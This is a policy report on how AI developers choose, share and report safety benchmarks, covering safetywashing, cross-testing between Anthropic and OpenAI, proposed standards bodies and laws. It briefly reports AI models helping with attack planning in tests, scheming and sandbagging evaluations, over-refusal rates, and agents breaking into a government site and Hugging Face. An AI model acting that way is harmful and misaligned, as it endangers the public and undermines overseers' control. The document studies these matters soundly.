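### A common test or one's own

A developer gains from using the same test as its competitors when it expects to score well against them. Yu and colleagues note that benchmarks often come with leaderboards, which recognise achievement and encourage competition. Using a well-known test also offers a developer protection from blame, the same incentive that drives reputational herding.

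To get this protection, a developer gives up control over the test. It can't adjust a common test to suit its model, and readers can see if the model comes last. A developer that writes its own test chooses the questions, the scoring and when to retire the test. It can also present the test as a sign of unusual expertise, which it can't do by running the same benchmark as everyone else.

Leading developers have a particular reason to avoid shared tests of dangerous abilities. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 might rank as less safe than the much older GPT-2 on such a test, because GPT-2 cannot design a weapon. A company with the most capable model would therefore expect to come last, unless it also reported how well its safeguards worked.

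Developers can run a few common tests to reassure people and add their own to stand out. The biology tests of 2025 fit this pattern, though shared suppliers would also produce it. Developers sometimes publish unflattering comparisons, as Meta did with Muse Spark's poor result on Agentic Misalignment.

### Safetywashing

A test can become popular because it makes the companies most likely to use it look good. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studied one way this could happen. Its title refers to presenting a gain in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can raise it by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety work.

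The researchers collected scores for dozens of models on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among chat models. They scored each safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical, zero when they are unrelated and −100% when they are reversed.

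| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| BBQ, questions with enough context to answer | Bias | 76.8% |
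| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −37.3% |
| HarmBench requests with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated so closely with capability that Ren and colleagues considered them open to safetywashing. The distinction between safety and capability benchmarks was also unclear. Researchers had used GPQA for safety work, for example, but the AI Index now lists it as a capability benchmark.

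In Spence's terms, a benchmark like TruthfulQA is easier to pass for the more capable developer, which may not be the safer one. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is still better in that respect, even if scores on the benchmark correlate highly with capability. But Ren and colleagues argue that such improvements would probably come anyway, so developers shouldn't claim them as the result of special safety work.

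*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* names public relations as one motive for safetywashing, and suggests this motive is strongest when public pressure or regulatory scrutiny is high. The paper's data can't establish this, because correlations between scores don't show why a company published them. The paper does give an example of misuse, though it doesn't show the motive. BBQ's creators included questions with enough context to answer them as a check on the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported better results on the questions with enough context as a gain in safety.

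Developers' wish to make their models look good can't fully explain which safety tests they report. If it were their main reason for choosing tests, those with the most capable models would report BBQ and avoid WMDP and HarmBench. Developers did report almost no results for the tests on the AI Index's safety list, which includes WMDP and HarmBench. But the list also includes BBQ, and at most two of the seven developers reported it.

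#### Later checks on safety benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks that tested the same thing usually ranked models in the same order, but safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often did not. Rankings depended more on how a test was scored than on its label. In particular, tests that used an AI model as a judge tended to rank models similarly.

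Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. In those cases, developers have converged on a bias test where they can score better by building more capable models.

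Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests also tended to score badly on over-refusal, which measures whether a model wrongly rejects harmless requests. A developer with a cautious model could therefore publish only the first score, and one with a permissive model only the second, and both would look responsible. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" or "refusal" may cover several different things.

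Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that three of them ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, came first on the AgentHarm benchmark but last on R-Judge's measure of how often a model recognises harmless behaviour as harmless. The AgentHarm score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a weak model can look safe because it is unable to finish the task.

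R-Judge's main score had a more basic flaw, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, though all five could tell safe from unsafe behaviour to some extent. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Even so, a customer who sees a single agent-safety score should ask how the model did on the other benchmarks.

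### Alarming results as publicity

Safetywashing makes a model look safer, but a developer may also gain by making it look dangerous. Leicht argues that findings about frightening new abilities attract journalists and suit developers, because a model that can scheme or break into computers must also be powerful. Developers can promote such findings by choosing which testers get access to a model and which results to feature in its system card.

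On this view, publicity favours tests that show a model can do something dangerous, because readers grasp that easily and pay less attention to how often it would. Leicht thinks a result of 1% makes almost as good a headline as one of 50%. Testers therefore have less reason to measure a model's tendencies carefully, although careful measurement might be more useful for deciding whether to release the model.

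His larger worry is that people will learn to ignore alarming results if developers keep publishing them and releasing the models anyway. He proposes that evaluations lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, so that outsiders can later check whether anyone raised a false alarm.

Leicht wrote when o1 was new, and alarming results can now cost developers sales. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. A developer that expects this reaction has less reason to exaggerate its model's abilities. But a suspension is also evidence to investors that the model is powerful, so publicity could still be part of the motive.

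*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from 2026, examines how such suspicions affect competitors. In its economic model, two AI companies each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both may wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a convincing warning then does not make them act together.

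Disclosure may not solve the problem, because if one company shows only its most alarming evidence, its rival may suspect a trick to slow it down and trust the evidence less. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it. Shared tests could help, since a company that already runs the same test can try to reproduce the result on its own model. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real companies distrust one another's warnings.

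### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers also consider their rivals when deciding how to act on test results. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly allowed for comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Under such a framework, a developer might weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

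| Company | Wording in the framework current in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would be small |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards after confirming the facts, but would say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if models with similar abilities and weaker security are publicly available |
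| Meta | Counts a threat as critical only if it would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers help beyond existing public tools, which might include other models |

One company's strict safeguards may protect few people if a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the attacker knows about the other model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both. Other harms grow with the number of users. A company that relaxes its safeguards against bad health advice exposes its own customers to that advice, whatever its rivals do.

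Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Ten separate decisions that each raised the total risk by 3% would together raise it by about 34%, although each company could call its own contribution minor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already warned that a similar comparison, with models that competitors were expected to release, could lead each company to act recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so.

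These clauses give developers a reason to use tests that allow comparison with rivals. To invoke one, a developer has to argue that another model is similarly capable, and the easiest evidence is a test run on both models. xAI's use of Cybench and Reflection AI's tests of other open-weight models supported such arguments. Developers may also be tempted to choose tests on which a rival's model looks especially dangerous. Williams and colleagues warn that a rival's published scores may be incomplete, exaggerated or the result of a different procedure.

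The clauses also make a framework a weaker signal of safety. A promise to keep expensive safeguards is most convincing when it binds a company that is losing business to less careful rivals. If the promise lapses in that situation, an unsafe developer can make it without giving up much. OpenAI's condition that it will stay more protective than the other developer preserves part of the signal, provided outsiders can check that OpenAI meets it.

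### The race to the top

Anthropic has a more hopeful account of competition, which it calls a "race to the top". If a leading developer adopts a good safety practice and publicises it, customers, staff and governments will ask its rivals why they don't do the same. The rivals then match or improve on the practice to protect their reputations. In signalling terms, even a reluctant developer has to take a safety test because audiences punish developers that don't.

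The spread of safety frameworks partly supports this account. OpenAI published a framework within months of Anthropic's first one, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. The Seoul summit took place that same month, so political pressure could explain Google DeepMind's timing just as well. Anthropic's release of Petri is a clearer example, because xAI built on the tool within months without any government asking it to.

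Meta's fuller reporting on Muse Spark is also consistent with the argument, and the company rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index. Criticism may have prompted the change, but Meta also had more capable models to test and new laws to prepare for.

Grades across the industry give less support. The Index graded eight companies in both winter 2025 and summer 2026. Only Meta's overall grade rose, while three companies' grades stayed the same and those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. The Index kept 35 of its indicators and added two, so the new ones may explain part of the decline. Some practices may also have improved while others got worse.

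Competition can also spread weaker commitments. Anthropic's first framework mentioned rivals' conduct only as a reason to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause, and by April 2025 the frameworks of the other five companies in the table also included some comparison with rivals. Those companies may have copied Anthropic or faced the same competition. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. The heads of several companies have since endorsed a pause, but they risk little by doing so because they would stop only if their main competitors did too.

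*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses when competition makes companies release AI too early. In its economic model, two companies choose between releasing now and testing first, and the one that releases first wins a larger share of the market. Even if testing would perfectly reveal whether an AI is safe, both may release early because neither wants to give the other a head start. This is more likely when the advantage of releasing first is large and when the two companies' technologies are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe.

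The model doesn't always predict a race to the bottom. When testing is less reliable, each company may wait for the other to release first and reveal the dangers. When an AI system is very likely to be unsafe, neither company releases it early. The paper's introduction discusses liability but doesn't include a reward for a good safety reputation, so the model can't rule out a race to the top. Its results suggest that a reputation for careful testing would have to be worth more than the market share a company loses by taking the time to test.

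Concern for reputation is most likely to improve the practices that outsiders can easily see, such as publishing a framework or naming a respected test. It is much harder for them to tell whether the testers had enough time, which results the company left out and whether a bad score would have stopped the release. A company competing for reputation can therefore improve its system card faster than its testing. The Index's reviewers noticed a similar gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring statements did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

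## Laws, joint testing and a common standards body

Reputation gives developers a reason to be seen using respected tests, but it doesn't determine which tests they use or how they run them. Developers can agree on both, or governments can set them by law. Agreeing is difficult even for companies that want to, because each would prefer the others to adopt its own test.

### Whose test to use

Suppose developer A has built a virology test, X, and developer B has built another, Y. Each prefers its own test, which its staff know well and have already run on its earlier models. But both gain if they use the same one, because customers and regulators can then compare their scores. In the table, the first number in each pair is the value to A and the second is the value to B.

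| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses Y | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

The outcome is stable if both use X or both use Y. If both use X, A would fall from 3 to 1 by switching alone, and B would fall from 2 to 1, so neither switches. The same is true if both use Y, with A's and B's numbers swapped. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

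The payoffs don't show which of the two outcomes will come about. If the developers choose separately and neither knows what the other will do, there is a third equilibrium, in which both choose partly at random. Let q be the probability that B uses X. A then expects:

from X: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

from Y: 1q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q

A is indifferent between the tests when these are equal, which happens at q = 1/3. So B uses X a third of the time and its own test, Y, two thirds of the time. By symmetry, A uses its own test, X, two thirds of the time. They match on X with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and on Y with the same probability, so they fail to match 5/9 of the time.

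Each developer then gets 5/3 on average, or about 1.67, which is less than the 2 it would get by giving in and using the other's test. Both would therefore be better off if they had some way to know which test to expect.

One developer can settle the choice by going first. If A publishes its results on test X before B has decided, B does best to use X too. Going first earns A an extra point, so both developers have a reason to hurry. If they commit to different tests at the same time, each is left with only 1 point.

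A neutral body can also settle the choice by announcing one of the tests. It doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because each developer does best by complying if it expects the other to comply. The body could also split the advantage, for example by choosing A's test for virology and B's for hacking. An outside supplier sometimes has the same effect without intending to. For example, the VCT belongs to SecureBio, so a developer that adopts it isn't conceding anything to a rival.

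Announcing a common test works only if each developer would rather switch to the other's test than have the two use different ones. Suppose each developer gets 2.5 instead of 1 when they use different tests, because its own test fits its models and policies well. A now does best with X whatever B does, and B does best with Y whatever A does. They therefore never match, and a neutral body that only announces a test has no effect. Customers and regulators might still want comparable scores, but the table doesn't include their benefit, and the developers have no reason to count it. Somebody would have to pay or compel the developers to use the same test. Refusal tests are probably closer to this case, since companies forbid different things, and the VCT is closer to the first case.

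### The exchange of tests in 2025

Two developers can avoid the choice if each runs its own tests on both companies' models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025, in the exercise from which Anthropic's auditing agent later spread. Bowman and colleagues ran Anthropic's tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared the results with those for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI ran its tests on the same six models.

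Each company tested the other's models through the interface for software developers, with some of the safety filters relaxed. The results therefore describe the models, not products such as ChatGPT, which can add further instructions and filters.

| Whose tests | Behaviour tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Helping with misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
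| Anthropic's | Sycophancy | Every model except o3 had some trouble with it |
| Anthropic's | Needless refusals | Rare, but most common in o3, at about 4% of extreme scenarios; under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| OpenAI's | Putting the system's instructions above the user's | The Claude models did as well as o3 or slightly better |
| OpenAI's | Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
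| OpenAI's | Avoiding false statements | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more false statements |
| OpenAI's | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

The misuse results were the most worrying. In Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning attacks and making bombs, often after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 gave some of the same help but needed more elaborate pretexts. Anthropic's auditing agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A Claude model then judged them without being told which model it was judging.

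Neither company's tests plainly favoured its own models. Anthropic found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI found Claude slightly ahead on following the system's instructions. OpenAI's comparison slightly favoured Claude, however, because it reused some prompts that human red-teamers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models, according to OpenAI's report on the exercise. Claude might have had different weaknesses that those prompts missed.

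A reader can't combine the two reports into one ranking, mainly because the companies ran Claude in different ways. Anthropic switched off extended thinking, the setting in which Claude reasons at length before it answers, while OpenAI usually left it on. This affected the results, since Claude resisted one kind of jailbreak better without reasoning, and Opus 4 also did better without it on OpenAI's scheming tests.

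Other differences came from the companies' software. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools didn't work with the interface the model needed. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that read a model's private reasoning. OpenAI dropped the tests that use a developer's instructions because the two companies structure those instructions differently. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, and after OpenAI accounted for them, Claude did as well as o3 on one jailbreak test. Both companies knew their own models far better than their rival's, and both warned against exact comparisons.

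The exercise did not require the developers to agree on whose test to use, but it left open how the tests should be run. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and concluded that more standard "scaffolding", the software that connects a test to a model, would make another round easier. It thought independent testers such as CAISI and AISI were well placed to help. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publishing, so that each could correct the other's misunderstandings.

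Such an exchange also depends on cooperation between companies that otherwise compete. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from using its tools in August 2025, the month the results came out. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

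### The cross-testing contract

Early reports in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic would formalize their cross-testing. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a notice from a Chinese financial news service, relays The Information's report that earlier that year the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers. Each company would have had access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised to keep none of the other's data.

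Reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their proposed deal to test each other's AI. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations still under way on 22 September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan writes for an investment site and relied on a podcast's summary, but the original article, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, supports his account. Its headline and its introduction, which places the idea in "the recent past", fit a lapsed deal better than ongoing talks. The talks had probably ended by late September, and there is no public evidence that the companies signed a deal.

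Ehsan suggests some reasons, though they are an outsider's guesses. A tester learns where a rival's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The promise to keep no data was presumably meant to prevent distillation. A competitor's written warning could also be costly in court if the company ignored it and someone was later harmed. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme for the whole industry, said the liability "would be enormous".

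Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes Musk's version of joint testing, in which companies would test one another's models before release. This would be more useful for safety than the contract Anthropic and OpenAI discussed, because a warning could still stop a launch. It would also be more demanding for the companies, which would have to show a competitor their unreleased models.

Ehsan argues that a voluntary scheme is unstable because the first company to join takes on the legal risk while those outside avoid it. A contract between two companies solves this problem for them, since both accept the same risk. But a third company, such as Google, could still stay out and have no warnings on file.

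### The planned standards authority

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that supported the development of the VCT, has pursued a more modest kind of agreement by working on taxonomies, which sort safety tests into kinds with agreed names. A taxonomy makes it easier to see whether two developers have run the same kind of test, which is useful when a term as common as "red-teaming" has no settled meaning. Companies can agree on names and still choose which tests to run, so this is an easy place to start.

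Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are now working to create an AI standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that they were already discussing one before 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for coordination. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

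The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. It is also unclear whether its testing standards would name particular tests, describe a procedure or only specify what a report must contain.

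The model for the authority is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel its members. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order that would have provided it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government.

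In late September the authority was still only a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the companies' target as the end of 2026 or early 2027. One news aggregator made the unconfirmed claim that the authority formally launched in early October, months ahead of that schedule. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from the start of December, reviews events since Amodei's essay. The October claim is probably wrong, because the article lists the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House but no new standards body.

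If the authority does start work, it will be both a leader and a standard-setter. Three of the most advanced developers would be using the same tests, and a fourth would gain from using them too. But a fourth developer, such as Meta or xAI, might reasonably doubt that the body was neutral if the developer's main competitors had chosen the tests.

The power to certify auditors might matter more than any list of tests, because a small group of certified auditors would probably use similar methods with each client, as outside testers already do.

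### Antitrust and who writes the rules

Competitors that meet to agree on safety tests could also agree on things that harm their customers. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the leading companies could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. According to Fladgate's lawyers, he warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out.

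The objection is stronger against agreements to limit releases than against agreements on how to test. Companies that agree on how to measure a model's knowledge of virology each remain free to release whatever they like. But if they also agree not to release any model above a certain score, they are jointly holding back a product, which is the kind of conduct antitrust law is meant to prevent. Agreeing on a test does make it possible to agree on a limit, though. In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. Such a limit needs a common test, because otherwise each company could pick a test that put its own model under the limit.

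In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators placed inside the companies and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help develop the next one. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies, especially those that sell a single family of models, can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but the many businesses with small custom models can't.

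If, for example, tests and audits cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on them, while a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10%.

Safety advocates reply, according to Axios, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. This is a reason to test some small models, but it doesn't make testing cheaper for the companies that build them.

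A better reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Common tests can also save a newcomer money. Reflection AI could get a virology test, a set of hacking challenges and an auditing tool from others instead of inventing its own. Sacks's argument about cost is therefore strongest against permanent inspectors and yearly audits, and fairly weak against shared tests.

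Neither reply addresses who chooses the tests. Suppose two developers each get 3 if they both use an easy test and 2 if they both use a hard one, because the hard one would force them to delay releases. If they use different tests, each gets 1. They will agree on the easy test even if the hard one would make the public much safer, which is a bad result whether or not any small competitor is harmed.

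The founders of a standards body could reduce the suspicion by giving seats to smaller companies and outside scientists, publishing their reasons for choosing each test, and letting anyone license the tests on equal terms. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. Amodei seems to agree at least partly, since he wrote of safety rules that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

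### What the laws require

A law can name a specific test, prescribe a procedure, or impose only a general duty to test and report. None of the main laws or proposals is known to name a specific test.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Names a test | Sets a procedure | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; developers choose whether to sign | No | In part | Assess severe risks, set measurable tiers, report to the regulator |
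| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | None reported | An audit, not a way of testing | Annual independent audit of compliance |
| Australia's proposal | No draft law yet | No | No | Manage risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents |
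| White House Accord | Voluntary | None reported | None reported | Internal controls, external auditor, board review |

The EU comes closest to prescribing how developers test. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Under the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply, tests should draw out a model's full abilities. The Code lists question sets, red-teaming and trials with human participants as examples of suitable methods. A developer could satisfy it with the VCT or with its own virology questions, but not with a careless test that left the model's abilities hidden.

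California's law works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish its thresholds and how it tests for them, and then follow what it has published. Two companies can comply while using entirely different tests, so the law pushes them towards similar documents more than similar testing, although it also makes their differences easier to see. Its effect depends heavily on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If officials treated one company's report as a good example, others might copy it without any change in the law.

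New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements in a second state. A company covered by both laws has good reason to write one framework that satisfies both, so the second law may change less than the first. *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam, also mentions Connecticut's narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Several bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but none has become law.

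From 2028, Illinois will also require developers to have their compliance independently audited every year. An auditor who checks whether each company followed its own published framework can approve two companies that use different tests. But auditors with several clients will probably develop a common checklist, and companies will learn what satisfies them. Auditing could therefore make testing more alike even under a law that doesn't name any tests.

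Australia's plan is the newest and the least definite. On 10 November 2026, the government announced that it would legislate for all companies with frontier models that want to operate in the country. The same day, it released the recommendations of a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including letting independent evaluators test the models and publishing a safety framework. A new regulator would enforce them, with "significant penalties" for companies that did not comply. The government has not said which companies would be covered or when the rules would start.

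The sixth Australian duty is to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. A clause like this could one day make a particular test compulsory without naming it in the law, by referring to whatever standard is current.

There are good reasons not to name specific tests in statutes. A law that named the original VCT would have gone out of date when SecureBio revised the test in July 2026, and a legislature could take years to drop a test that experts had come to doubt. If a law refers to an outside standard instead, experts can replace a saturated test in months. But whoever writes the standard is then in effect writing law, which makes the worry about companies choosing their own tests more serious.

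It is too early to tell how much these laws have changed which tests developers run. One case suggests that developers don't need a law to adopt a common test. Reflection AI, a newcomer that probably earns too little to count as a large developer under California's law, still reported the VCT and several other shared tests with its first open-weight model. The laws' effect is easier to see in the lists of risks, as with OpenAI's second framework.

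### The White House Accord and AISI's best practice

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and on 3 December officials met their representatives to set deadlines. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the companies as SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of December, each was to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it would check that the models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, the companies were to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

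These promises are about organisation, so the six companies could keep all of them and still test for different things if each writes its own internal standards.

OpenAI's arrangements are an example of what the Accord may lead to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has given outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

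OpenAI said that this work also supports its commitments under the Accord. The Accord was probably only one of its reasons, because OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had worked with outside testers for years. Transluce's task, finding what OpenAI's tests miss, is the most relevant to how developers choose tests. An outsider who knows what other companies measure is likely to recommend that OpenAI measure some of the same things.

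The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying to develop common practice without imposing requirements. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent, and invited developers to help work them out. AISI says best practice could later inform formal technical standards. It also notes that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. A standard that covered only pre-release tests would address those risks too late.

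AISI has some of the qualities a neutral body needs. It doesn't sell AI models, it has tested those of several companies, and it can compare methods that rivals would not show to one another. If it recommended a procedure for running a well-known test, developers that wanted comparable scores could adopt that procedure without conceding anything to a competitor.

AISI has no power to insist on seeing a model, however. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of evidence of safety before release. Until Parliament fills those gaps, a developer can refuse to run AISI's recommended test or to let AISI run it.

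## What shared tests reveal and what they miss

A law, a standards body or a popular supplier could lead developers to use the same safety tests. Shared tests would make AI safer only if they helped developers find more dangers, or act on them sooner, than separate tests would.

### What a common test adds

The most obvious benefit of a shared test is that it lets people compare results, though developers have to run it in the same way. When they measure attack success rates, for example, they need to use the same number of attempts and the same judge. A shared test also reduces duplicated work. SecureBio collected human experts' scores on the VCT once, and six developers have since reported results on the test.

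Outsiders can repeat a common test if they have access to it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4 on a set of coding problems. Nobody outside a company can do this with its private tests. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research has its priorities backwards, because researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition experiment but can seldom check a company's claim that its model gives no dangerous help with weapons.

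Finally, a common test leaves less room for selective reporting. If every other developer reports the same five tests, a missing score stands out.

### Three models with the same dangerous trait

The main argument against a common test is that every developer will miss whatever it misses. Suppose three developers' models share a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to sabotage work when nobody is watching. Each developer's test misses the trait with probability 0.2. If the three tests are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

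0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three developers use one common test, and it gives the same result for all three models, the chance is 20%. That is 25 times as high, although no developer's test has become worse.

The first of two replies is that developers can pool their money and experts to build a better common test. But to match three independent tests, it would have to miss the trait no more than 0.8% of the time, which would be hard to achieve.

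The second reply is that separate tests are rarely independent. The people who write them read the same papers and make the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trait is of a kind that no current method can detect. Otherwise, each test misses it independently with probability 1/9, so that each still misses it 20% of the time overall. The chance that all three miss it is then:

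0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%

A shared test now only has to halve its miss rate, from 20% to 10%, to match the three separate tests. Developers might achieve that by pooling their effort.

The calculation also assumes that one detection is enough, which is true only if the developer that finds the trait warns the others and they act on the warning. If each developer relies only on its own test, the chance that all three find the trait matters more.

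| | One common test | Three independent tests | Three tests that share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer finds the trait | 80% | 99.2% | 90% |
| All three find it | 80% | 51% | 63% |
| Average number of models that slip through | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With independent tests, there is a 49% chance that at least one developer releases its model without knowing about the trait, compared with 20% with a common test. Separate tests are still better at discovering a danger, but developers get little of that benefit if they keep their findings to themselves. Companies that use different tests therefore have a reason to share their results.

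### Shared habits among test makers

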